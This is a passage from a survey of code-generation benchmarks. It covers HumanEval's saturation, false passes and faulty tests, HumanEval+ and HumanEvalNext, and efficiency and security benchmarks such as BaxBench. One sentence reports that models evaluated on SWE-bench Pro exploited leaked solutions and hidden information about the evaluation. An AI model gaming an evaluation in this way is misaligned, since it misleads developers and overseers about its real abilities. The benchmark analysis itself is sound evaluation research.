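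LiveCodeBench prompts are much longer than HumanEval's descriptions, which average 231 characters. They state the limits on the input, specify its format and include worked examples, so a model can often recover what a vague sentence leaves out. Some models score too low on LiveCodeBench to fall much further, but this can't be the main reason for the difference, because GPT-5-mini scored 52.5% there both before and after the rewording.

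Many individual results on LiveCodeBench also changed, even though the averages were stable. After the vaguer rewording, the average model solved 41 problems it had failed before and failed 43 it had solved. On HumanEval it gained 8 and lost about 20, so the result changed on roughly one problem in six. Repeating the original test with greedy decoding would not have shown these changes.

### The rise from 28.8% to saturation

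Scores have risen far more since 2021 than any of these effects could explain. The table lists one model per year, with its pass@1 on HumanEval's original tests.

| Year of model | Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex, largest version | 28.8% |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002, a later Codex | 45.9% |
| 2023 | CodeLlama-34B | 51.2% |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4% |
| 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 96.3% |

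Chen and colleagues measured the first score, Cassano and colleagues the second, and Akli and colleagues the rest. The models for 2023 and 2024 have downloadable weights, so the table probably understates the best scores of those years.

GPT-5-mini solved 158 of the 164 problems (96.3%). If it had solved one more, no other model could do significantly better. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Even small models reach saturation with repeated sampling. In the tests by Sassella and colleagues, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b both had a pass@8 of 99.4%, or 163 problems.

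*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, shows that two models with similar scores on a saturated benchmark can differ widely on another. On HumanEval+, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96.4% and Gemma 4 31B scored 96.1%. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in real software projects, they scored 75.2% and 15.5%.

### Who still reports HumanEval in 2026

The developers of leading models have largely stopped reporting HumanEval. Kadam names DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents, as the coding benchmarks most often reported at the main launches of 2026. The change had begun by 2025. In Sassella and colleagues' list of the benchmarks in several developers' own papers, HumanEval appears for Llama 3, from 2024, but not for Qwen3 or gpt-oss, from 2025.

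HumanEval still appears in reports on small models and on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer requests. *No Second Run* (November 2026) uses HumanEval, HumanEval+ and MultiPL-E to evaluate its base model, but measures the model's abilities as an agent with tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues. *IronLLM* (2026) uses HumanEval and MBPP for base models with about 0.6 billion parameters, although its developers consider most existing benchmarks too hard for models of that size.

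*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models called Metis-1.6, gives HumanEval+ scores of 29.9% and 16.5% for its own two base models. Its scores for other models are as far apart as 7.9% and 53.1%. HumanEval+ is informative for models at this level, unlike the harder 2026 AIME mathematics contest, on which almost every base model in the report scored zero.

### Keeping or retiring the benchmark

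One argument for keeping HumanEval is that it takes little compute to run. Four completions per problem come to 656 short functions, and testing them doesn't require copies of large software projects. The problems have also stayed the same since 2021, so a developer can compare a new small model with older ones, as long as the harness is the same.

Developers also want a test they can repeat many times during training. Wang gives an example from SWE-bench Verified that compares two training runs started from the same model. The difference between them was only marginally significant with one attempt per problem, but averaging over five successive versions of each model made it clear. Averaging also helps on HumanEval, but less. It cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of problems, because every version is tested on the same problems. Developers may also adjust the test during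 a project. *IronLLM* describes refining the prompts for several benchmarks, partly to make the score curves steadier. Such changes are useful within a project but make the scores harder to compare with those from other projects.

The case for retiring HumanEval is strongest for models that score near the top, where its results can be misleading as well as uninformative. Kadam tested a technique in which Gemma 4 31B plans a program before writing it and a ranking program then selects one of four attempts. The model's HumanEval+ score fell from 96.1% to 85.6%. On contest problems published after its training, its score rose from 27.7% to 30.6%, a change within the margin of error. Other techniques showed the same pattern, and a loss as large as the one on HumanEval+ would have been detectable on the contest problems.

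Kadam suggests that the model may have seen the HumanEval problems in training, or that a score so close to the maximum can hardly move except down. The second explanation seems incomplete, since a ceiling prevents gains but does not by itself cause a model to solve 17 fewer problems. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on HumanEval+ would have rejected the technique for harming a skill, though results on the newer problems show no sign of that harm.

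Kadam still ran HumanEval+ as a link to earlier work, and the review calls it a "legacy anchor". That use makes sense as long as nobody ranks leading models by it. A base model that scores 30% has room to improve, but a chat model that scores 96% fails only about six problems, and faulty tests may account for some of those failures.

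## How thoroughly the unit tests check a solution

Wrong programs that pass every test (false passes) raise a model's score, and correct programs that fail a test (false failures) lower it. Generating more completions per problem corrects neither error, because the tests stay the same.

No finite set of tests can rule out false passes. A function that takes a list of integers has unlimited possible inputs, so someone could always write a program that is right on the tested inputs and wrong on all the others. The MBPP completion that recognised only the Woodall number 383 was nearly such a program. A failed test proves a program wrong only if the function is supposed to handle that input and the expected result is right.

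*UniCode* (2025) scores a set of tests by the share of correct programs it accepts and the share of incorrect programs it rejects. Adding a test can't make a rejected program pass, so it can only reduce the number of incorrect programs accepted. But if the added test is faulty, it can also cause correct programs to be rejected.

### A wrong solution to problem 58

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for a function `common` that returns the distinct elements two lists share, in sorted order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a ChatGPT solution that sorts the shared elements correctly but converts them to a set in its last line. A Python set does not preserve order, so this can undo the sorting. The function below has the same flaw.

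```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first three rows of the table are HumanEval tests, and the last is an input that Liu and colleagues added.

| First list | Second list | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
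| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The order is wrong because of how the standard Python interpreter stores sets. It puts the members of a small set into eight slots, and the slot for a small whole number is its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. A programmer who tried a few single-digit examples could easily miss the error.

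### How common false passes are

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives an early estimate of how many passing solutions are wrong. The researchers randomly chose 50 HumanEval problems on which a one-billion-parameter model had passed the tests within 200 attempts. They read one passing solution to each and judged 30% of them wrong. With only 50 solutions, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The figure also comes from a weak model given many attempts, and therefore many chances to produce a wrong program that happens to pass.

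*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) manually checked solutions by six models and found 557 wrong ones, 19 of which had passed HumanEval's tests. This is a share of the wrong solutions, not of the passing ones, so it does not contradict the 30%. The 19 is a minimum, because manual checkers also miss errors.

The number of tests is a poor measure of how thoroughly they check a solution. In the AlphaCode study, APPS had about 21 tests per problem, nearly three times as many as HumanEval, yet 60% of the accepted solutions that the researchers read were wrong. Many tests may cover similar cases, and some problems can have very few tests even when the average is high. For their own set of contest problems, CodeContests, the researchers generated more tests by altering existing inputs and removed problems that a program could pass by always printing the same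 answer. The share of false passes fell from 62% to 4%.

CodeContests also has many false failures, and the generated tests account for some of them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some of the generated tests use altered inputs that break the problem's rules, such as zero where the description promises a positive integer. Other problems allow several right answers, but their tests accept only one. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) estimate in *LiveCodeBench* that about a quarter of problems have several right answers, and they try to filter such problems out of their own benchmark.

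Tests can also fail to run. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) audited a published dataset that pairs correct programs with buggy ones. In its MBPP part, each test defined a checking function but never called it, so every program that loaded without error passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the checking functions, no buggy program passed.

### How EvalPlus adds tests

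Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates new inputs for an existing benchmark and uses a trusted solution to compute the expected results. They applied it to HumanEval to produce HumanEval+.

EvalPlus begins by asking ChatGPT for "seed" inputs. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to find difficult cases. A language model is useful because some functions accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which random generation would almost never produce. Three such prompts gave about 30 seeds per problem.

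Asking ChatGPT for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes the rest by mutation. It picks an input from the pool at random and changes it according to its data type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or replaces an item in a list. For example, adding 1 to the first item of `[5, 8, 1]` gives `[6, 8, 1]`, which exposes the bug in problem 58. Each valid new input joins the pool and can itself be mutated. The target was 1,000 additional inputs per problem, within an hour.

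Mutation can also produce inputs that the function was not meant to handle, as the CodeContests example shows. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is a condition on the input, such as `n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates it. Without contracts, a correct completion could fail just because it handles an invalid input differently from the reference solution.

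EvalPlus judges a completion by running it and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, a method called differential testing. Nobody has to work out the expected outputs by hand, but the reference solution has to be correct, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all 164 reference solutions.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, with a minimum of 12 and a maximum of 1,100. To save time, Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with about 16 per problem. They listed what the full set achieves and then repeatedly picked the test that added most, until the smaller set achieved the same. They tried three definitions of what a test achieves:

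- It runs a branch of the reference solution, meaning one of the paths the code can take at an `if`.
- It detects an artificial bug that they had planted in the reference solution, such as `<` changed to `<=`.
- It detects a wrong completion written by another model.

GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on HumanEval+. With tests chosen only to cover branches, it still scored 86.0%, so those tests caught few of its errors. Running every line of a program is therefore a weak check. In problem 58, every test runs the faulty last line, but only certain numbers reveal the fault. GPT-4 scored 82.9% with tests chosen to catch planted bugs and 78.7% with tests chosen to catch other models' mistakes. The tests that caught other models' mistakes also caught most of GPT-4's, so models seem to share many mistakes.

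### How far scores fell on HumanEval+

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on both versions. The table shows some of the results with greedy decoding.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 |
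| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 |

The paper reports each drop as a percentage of the original score. The largest drop with greedy decoding was 23.1%, for a version of InCoder that went from 26 solved problems to 20. The largest drop for pass@100 was 28.9%. Pass@100 is more vulnerable to weak tests because a single false pass among 100 completions can make an unsolved problem count as solved.

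Some rankings changed as well. Phind-CodeLlama solved three fewer problems than ChatGPT on HumanEval but six more on HumanEval+. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval and solved two more problems on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original tests misranked these models and that both open models are better than ChatGPT.

The second conclusion is stronger than the data support. With one completion per problem, a lead of two problems can't be statistically significant, and a lead of six is significant only if the weaker model solved nothing that the stronger one missed. The paper's pass@1 scores from repeated sampling also show no reversal. Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests (71.6% against 69.4%), and WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on both versions. The fall in scores is much better established than the changes in rank,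 because the same completions were run on both sets of tests and every additional failure comes from an added test.

### Wrong reference solutions

Liu and colleagues compared their rewritten solutions with HumanEval's reference solutions and found defects in 18 (11%) of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. Its reference solution rejects a date if `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day above 30, whatever the month. The solution therefore rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposes the mistake, which brackets around the two conditions on the day would fix.

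Such an error rarely affects scores on the original benchmark, because most tests contain their own expected results and the harness does not run the reference solution. It matters when someone uses that solution to generate more tests or to label programs as correct. Farrag needed reliable labels for a study of language models as code reviewers, so he ran HumanEval's original reference solutions on HumanEval+. Seventeen of the 164 failed, and four could not be assessed.

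Farrag then compared the disputed programs with their written descriptions. There were 34 disputes, including those over programs from MBPP and QuixBugs, a small collection of buggy programs.

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| The program has a real defect | 19 |
| The description leaves the input or the answer open | 8 |
| A program labelled buggy meets its description | 4 |
| The tests expect the wrong output | 3 |

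In 15 of the 34 cases, the disagreement did not show that a supposedly correct program was wrong, so counting every failed test as a bug would have overstated the number of defective solutions.

HumanEval+ also has faults. Farrag confirmed a defect in the original reference solution to problem 141 that HumanEval+'s tests do not detect. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excludes problem 32 because the reference solution failed those tests in that study's harness.

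### Mistakes in the problem descriptions

Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, examined a random sample of 132 HumanEval prompts. Two researchers classified the faults independently and a third settled their disagreements.

| Fault | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Spelling or grammar error | 17.4% |
| Function name does not match its purpose | 9.1% |
| Unclear description | 1.5% |
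| Wrong example | 1.5% |

The last two figures represent only two prompts each, and even those are debatable. Siddiq and colleagues count one example as wrong because it calls a function on an empty list and shows a blank line instead of `None`. But Python's interactive prompt prints nothing when a function returns `None`, so the example follows the doctest convention, although a reader could easily misunderstand it.

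Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* that the docstring of Problem 47 wrongly gives 15 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20. The two middle values are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. Farrag found two problems in which a printed example conflicts with the value the benchmark expects. A model that follows the example will fail the test.

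Other faults are more careless than misleading. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) lists two prompts (81 and 149) whose examples do not match the function's signature. Problem 64 still begins with a "FIX" note to add more test cases. Four prompts have no examples.

Untidy formatting seems to have little effect on a capable model. Thureck and colleagues gave GPT-4o each problem ten times. It passed 88.6% of attempts with the original prompts and 90.1% with the same text, spelling mistakes included, in a uniform JSON layout. When they had a small Mistral model rewrite the descriptions for clarity, the pass rate fell to 74.8%, so an automatic clean-up can lower the pass rate more than the faults it is meant to fix.

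Siddiq and colleagues corrected the prompts by hand and retested five models. With all corrections, GPT-3.5's pass@1 on the Python problems rose from 24.9% to 27.5%. The results are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues had measured about 70% for ChatGPT, which used the same family of models. Most of the failures in the newer test therefore probably came from the harness or the settings. These failures could have hidden any effect of the wording.

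Liu and colleagues note that many docstrings do not specify which inputs are allowed or what should happen in exceptional cases. A model can then choose a reasonable interpretation and fail because whoever wrote the tests had a different one in mind.

### HumanEvalNext and the BenchFrame method

Koohestani and colleagues argue that most revisions of HumanEval improve one aspect and copy the remaining faults. In their method, BenchFrame, reviewers examine the whole benchmark, record recurring faults, correct them, have an independent person check the changes, and then rerun models. Applying BenchFrame to HumanEval by hand took over 100 hours, plus 16 for the independent check, and produced HumanEvalNext.

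The revised version of HumanEval has corrected reference solutions, descriptions and examples, and type annotations on every function (the original has them only for the first 30 problems). Its tests are simple equality checks where possible, so that more problems can be translated into other languages. It averages 16 assertions per problem, up from 8, and only 2 problems have fewer than five, down from 34. The new cases include negative numbers, zeros, empty inputs and unusual symbols. Some problems are also deliberately harder than in the original.

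Koohestani and colleagues tested ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. Half of them appear below.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nxcode-CQ | 87.2% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 87.2% | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| deepseek-coder | 80.2% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| Magicoder | 76.8% | 71.3% | 53.7% |
| CodeLlama | 50.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% |

Across all ten models, scores fell by an average of 31.2 points (median 26.0) from HumanEval to HumanEvalNext, and by an average of 11.3 points (median 7.1) from HumanEval to HumanEval+. HumanEval+ keeps the original problems but checks solutions more strictly, so the smaller drops estimate the effect of stricter tests. The other 19.9 points of the average drop to HumanEvalNext combine the effects of harder problems, reworded prompts and different tests. Separating these effects would require changing one factor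 at a time.

The averages also depend heavily on CodeQwen1.5, which lost 41.5 points on HumanEval+, while no other model lost more than 17.4. Without it, the averages are 26.2 and 7.9 points. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that its original score may reflect leaked problems. A mismatch between model versions or settings seems a likelier cause, because a model that had memorised correct solutions would still pass additional tests of the same problems.

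Other results also show signs of such a mismatch. Every HumanEvalNext score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 164, but some HumanEval scores, such as 80.22%, do not. Those scores probably come from runs with several completions per problem, so differences between harnesses may explain part of the drops in score.

Harder problems and false failures can both lower scores, so a lower score is not proof that a benchmark has become more accurate. Koohestani and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3-mini model revise HumanEval automatically, and two reviewers slightly preferred its problems to the hand-made ones. But nine of the ten models scored lower on the automatic version, and deepseek-coder fell from 58.5% to 35.4%. The reviewers had noticed faults in the automatic version, including solutions that made unintended assumptions. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of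 the additional fall came from such faults.

### What more tests cannot settle

When new tests take their expected results from a reference solution that contains an error, a correct completion fails and a completion with the same error passes. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by rewriting HumanEval's solutions, but the rewritten solutions can also be wrong. For one problem in MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP, Farrag found that the reference solution had the same defect as the program it was supposed to check.

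Farrag's later checks suggest that programs that pass good tests often still contain errors. He had accepted 424 programs as correct because they passed the strongest public tests available, but further counterexamples exposed defects in 79 of them. At least 28 of the 79 were Java translations, many with faults specific to Java. The search concentrated on programs that language models had rejected when reviewing them, so the remaining programs may contain other defects. In 29 of 39 cases confirmed in one round, a model had correctly identified the fault that the tests had missed.

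Tests cannot settle an ambiguous specification either. If a docstring does not say whether a function must accept negative numbers, testing it with one imposes an interpretation, and so does a contract that excludes them. The same ambiguity arises at numerical limits. In Farrag's study, 29 programs went wrong only at such limits, and whether they count as defective depends on how literally one reads a description written for a beginner's exercise. He reports his results with and without them.

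### Measuring and replacing test suites

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) tries to measure whether a set of tests is adequate instead of relying on its size. It starts from a table of ones and zeros that records which wrong programs fail which tests. If two programs fail exactly the same tests, the second adds no information about those tests. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows in which none can be produced by combining the others. It gives the size of the smallest useful set of wrong programs and an upper limit on the number of tests needed. The measure depends on the wrong programs collected, so it can't account for a mistake that none of them makes.

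Coding agents can also search for missing tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents received a problem statement and one reference solution, and looked for inputs on which accepted programs fail. OpenAI's Codex found 589 verified false passes among 20,375 submissions, or 2.9%. Five agent set-ups together found at least 906, so 2.9% understates the true share.

A similar effort on a scientific programming benchmark found correct solutions that had been marked as failures. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes a problem-by-problem audit that corrected wrong reference results, overly strict numerical tolerances, grading that depended on random numbers, and self-contradictory prompts. On four parts of one problem, all four models tested before and after the corrections went from failing to passing.

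Tests for larger software tasks have the same weakness as tests for short functions. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines models' repairs to the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. An auditor searched for inputs on which a model's repair and the official one behave differently, and overturned the passing results of 26.8% of the repairs that had passed every test. Some of these repairs may still be correct, since a repair can differ from the official one and satisfy the original request.

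*SWE-Proof* also tries replacing tests with proofs. It gave models a formal specification (a mathematical statement of what the code must do) and used a proof checker to verify their code against it for every possible input. With the formal specification, only 0.9 points of the pass rate came from repairs that passed the tests but failed verification. With a structured specification in ordinary English, 17.8 points came from repairs that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official repair. Proofs cover the inputs that tests miss, but someone still has to write the specification, and if it is wrong, an incorrect program can pass verification.

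## Which programming skills and software qualities are left out

HumanEval and MBPP contain hardly any problems on trees, graphs, classes or other topics beyond a first programming course. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) measured this imbalance by asking five computer science postgraduates to label all 164 HumanEval problems and a random 164 from MBPP. All five had at least three years' experience of Python and competitive programming. For each problem, they chose the concept most important for solving it from a list of 38 compiled from three coding websites. They also rated each problem easy, medium or hard, and the majority rating counted.

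| Label | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concept | about 78% | about 78% |
| Intermediate concept | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Advanced concept | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Easy | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Medium | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard | 0.6% | 0% |

Mathematics, control flow, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions account for 72% of HumanEval and 77% of MBPP. Fourteen concepts never appear, including linked lists, trees, graphs and object-oriented programming. Advanced concepts make up 1.1% of HumanEval, which is fewer than two problems, so a model that failed all of them would lose about one point. Translating the problems into other programming languages doesn't change this mix.

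The difficulty ratings are less reliable than the concept labels. The five raters enter programming competitions, so they probably find more problems easy than most programmers would, and all five agreed on only 39% of the HumanEval problems. Giving each problem only one concept label also hides combinations, such as a problem that needs both sorting and careful conditions.

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, classified HumanEval by what makes a problem difficult. They studied the mistakes of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder and derived seven kinds of challenge:

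- a long description with irrelevant details
- newly invented rules
- a solution that depends on a clever shortcut
- unstated common sense
- special cases
- many steps or constraints
- knowledge of Python and its packages

An eighth category, for problems that need only elementary skills, contains 17.7% of HumanEval. Another 20.1% of the problems mainly require knowledge of Python, and the models made few mistakes in either group. Together the two groups make up 38% of the set, about half the share that Yadav and colleagues' annotators labelled basic (78%). The two figures are compatible because a problem that uses only loops and lists can still have many steps.

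### How models fared on replacement problems

Yadav and colleagues wrote PythonSaga, a more balanced set of 185 problems spread almost evenly over the concepts. They took problems from the websites GeeksforGeeks and LeetCode and rewrote them with everyday settings. For example, finding the longest part of a string with no repeated character became finding the longest row of cars with no repeated brand at a car show. GPT-4 solved 12.4% of the problems with one completion and 33.1% with ten. GPT-3.5 solved 7.2% with one, and the best open model, Code Llama Python 13B, solved 4.1%.

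Below the top models, PythonSaga's ranking differs greatly from HumanEval's. Nxcode-CQ and CodeQwen1.5 both scored 87.2% on HumanEval in Koohestani and colleagues' tests, but only 0.6% on PythonSaga. Phi-2, with less than half as many parameters, scored 3.0% on PythonSaga. Yadav and colleagues found that many completions had invalid syntax or stopped halfway, and they name Nxcode among the worst models for stopping halfway, so unfamiliar concepts are probably not the main reason for the low scores.

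The problems may also be flawed. The one problem the paper prints in full asks whether a number of toys can be shared equally in any way other than one toy per child or all toys to one child. This amounts to testing whether the number is prime, a task HumanEval already includes. The prompt calls for reading the number from user input, although the function receives it as an argument. The last test expects "No, it is possible" for two toys, but the reference solution returns "No, it is not possible". Unless this is a misprint, no correct completion can pass.

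No model solved any PythonSaga problem on basic data structures, even though this is one of the most common concepts in HumanEval. This also suggests that some problems or tests are faulty. The concept labels are still good evidence of what HumanEval omits, but the low PythonSaga scores don't reliably show that models lacked those skills.

MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) is more informative. Dai and colleagues' team of twelve, all with a master's or doctorate in computer science, wrote 30 problems for each of the seven challenges. Descriptions average 168 words, and each problem has about 14 tests. One problem places two towns on a straight road between two companies. In the morning, *a* people walk from the left town to the left company and *b* to the right one, while *c* people walk from the right town to the left company and *d* to the right one. The task is to count how many times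 people meet. Only the *b* and *c* groups walk towards each other, so the answer is *b* × *c*, but GPT-4 also added *a* × *d*, even though those two groups walk away from each other.

GPT-4o scored 91.0% on HumanEval and 51.1% on MHPP. GPT-4 Turbo scored 45.1% on MHPP, DeepSeek-V2.5 42.0% and GPT-3.5 29.6%. Dai and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as closely correlated, based on a plot with no correlation coefficient. The gaps between models' scores changed more than their ranking. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B scored close to GPT-4o on HumanEval but well below it on MHPP.

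The larger Gemma 2 and Mixtral models improved on the smaller ones by much less on MHPP than on HumanEval, which Dai and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting to HumanEval. A hard test can also produce this pattern, because weak models' scores are squeezed together near the bottom. Gemma 2's MHPP score rose from 5.8% with 2 billion parameters to 16.1% with 9 billion, a gain of only about ten points even though the larger model solved nearly three times as many problems.

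Comparisons between challenges are uncertain. GPT-4o solved 60.1% of the problems with invented rules and 36.3% of those that need a shortcut, but each figure comes from only 30 problems and has a standard error of up to nine points. The paper reports much narrower intervals, mostly within half a point, but these cover only the variation between completions.

### Libraries, classes and whole projects

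Making standalone functions harder does not test whether a model can write functions that depend on other code. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites an analysis of real codebases in which over 70% of functions depended on code outside themselves. Other benchmarks add such dependencies step by step.

BigCodeBench (Zhuo, Vu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can use external libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or reading web pages. Its 1,140 tasks use 139 libraries. At launch, the best models solved about 60% of the tasks, while people solved 97%. A model can fail these tasks by misremembering how to call a library function, but most HumanEval problems don't require such calls.

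ClassEval (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can write a whole Python class, a group of functions that share data and call one another. All eleven models in the original study did much worse on ClassEval's 100 tasks than on HumanEval. The study also found that skill at writing single functions did not fully reflect skill at writing classes.

CoderEval (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) takes 230 Python and 230 Java functions from open-source projects and sorts them by how much surrounding code they need. The three models in its first evaluation did substantially better on the standalone functions. HumanEval tests standalone functions, which are easier and less common than functions that depend on surrounding code.

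SWE-bench, also from 2023, gives a model an entire project and a user's report of a problem. The model has to find the relevant files and change them. Tests that failed because of the problem must then pass, and tests for the rest of the project must not break. The best model in the original paper solved about 2% of the problems.

By September 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks, was 97.0%. According to Kadam, the evaluation company vals.ai has archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI had stopped using it in February because of contamination and faulty tests. In a sample of tasks that models often failed, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

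SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, soon had problems too. An audit found that models were exploiting leaked solutions and hidden information about the evaluation, and they scored substantially worse once the auditors removed these. Both benchmarks use the projects' own tests, which developers wrote to check one particular repair.

DeepSWE avoids this with tasks and tests written from scratch. An independent judge disputed its verdicts in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-bench Pro. In Kadam's tests, the three leading closed models each solved between 75% and 77% of DeepSWE's tasks, so it could still measure further progress. HumanEval, BigCodeBench, ClassEval and CoderEval are not among the benchmarks most often reported at the main launches of 2026.

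### Running time

HumanEval gives a slow function the same score as a fast one if both are correct and finish before the time limit. Its test inputs are mostly small, so a prime test that tries every smaller number as a divisor passes, as does one that stops at the square root. EffiBench compares the running times of model-written programs with those of efficient human solutions to the same LeetCode problems. GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long on average.

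Running time is hard to measure reliably. One study that Kadam cites found that a program's measured time varied by 12% between runs, while its processor instruction count varied by 0.03%. EvalPerf therefore counts instructions and uses inputs large enough to expose slow methods. Another study repeated 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks 30 times and found that only 6.11% of the solutions the benchmarks supplied as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions on the tests provided.

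Kadam compared 22 techniques for making generated code faster, and the conclusion depended on the measure. All 22 improved the timing score on EffiBench over a single ordinary completion, but only nine improved the instruction count on EvalPerf.

Kadam also tested whether models that solve more problems write faster code. Across thirteen current models, the share of new programming contest problems a model solved had a correlation of only 0.22 with its EvalPerf score and 0.15 with its score on Mercury, another efficiency benchmark (correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship). Kadam concludes that stronger models do not write faster code by default.

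The result is different when the task is to speed up existing software. Across the same models, scores on DeepSWE correlated at 0.95 with scores on GSO and at 0.98 with scores on SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks of performance improvements in real projects. Stronger models thus seem better at optimising code when asked to, even though they do not do it unprompted. Part of the correlation may arise because a model has to handle a large project competently before it can speed anything up.

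Tests that check only correctness miss differences in speed. In ProxyWar, where models write programs that play games and solve puzzles, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a Sudoku solver that would have passed such a test. DeepSeek-R1's solver tried digits in order and undid its mistakes. GPT-4.1's used two well-known techniques for choosing which square and digit to try next, but it was nearly 28 times slower because the extra bookkeeping took more time in Python than it saved.

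### Security

A function can return the right result for every ordinary input and still let an attacker take over the computer it runs on. HumanEval has no tests for such vulnerabilities, and most of its functions don't handle anything an attacker would want.

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests the security of model-written backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests. It combines each of 28 applications, such as a forum and a service that stores credit card numbers, with each of 14 frameworks in six programming languages. A framework supplies the basic structure of a web application. In each of the 392 resulting tasks, the model writes a complete backend.

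The harness starts the backend in an isolated container and sends it ordinary requests to check that it works. It then attacks the backend, in some cases by sending malicious requests, such as for files that the user should not see. Other attacks examine the data the program has stored, looking for problems such as passwords kept in the database without proper protection. The same tests work for every framework because they use only the application's web interface and its stored data.

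One of the applications is a calculator that receives an expression such as `2 + 3 * 4` and returns the result. The shortest solution passes the text to Python's `eval`, which executes it as code. This answers every arithmetic question correctly, but a user can send a command instead of a sum and the server will run it. A safe version has to check the input first. Secure solutions were on average 5.9% longer than working but insecure ones across all tasks, and 15.1% longer for the calculator.

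When the benchmark launched in 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working backends, about 60%. Attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs from each model. o3-mini had the highest share of backends that both worked and withstood every attack, at 35%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also beat o1 on this measure, so ranking the models by correctness would not have identified the safest one. The shares of secure backends are upper limits, because a program that withstands these attacks may be vulnerable to others.

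Vero and colleagues also tried adding a general reminder to follow security practices, which helped the three reasoning models but not the others. Naming the specific vulnerabilities to avoid helped every model, but it generally reduced the number of working programs. This approach is also unrealistic, since a developer would have to know the weaknesses in advance.

Scores have since risen considerably. In Kadam's tests from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a working and secure backend in 58.5% of cases with one attempt. The other two leading closed models scored at least 56.2%, and the leading models with downloadable weights scored between 40.4% and 52.5%. The gap between working code and secure code is wider on SusVibes, which tests coding agents in existing projects. Each leading model's pass rate there was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security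 tests.

Many studies use static analysers instead of attacks. These programs search code for suspicious patterns without running it, which takes little effort but is unreliable. On the same generated code, the analyser Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of programs and CodeQL between 9% and 17%. Fewer warnings are also weak evidence of safer code. Kadam compared 29 techniques for writing secure code with the simple alternative of generating several completions and selecting one with few warnings. Twenty-three techniques produced fewer warnings than this alternative on one benchmark, but only six produced a larger share of code that was both working and secure on another.

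### Maintainability

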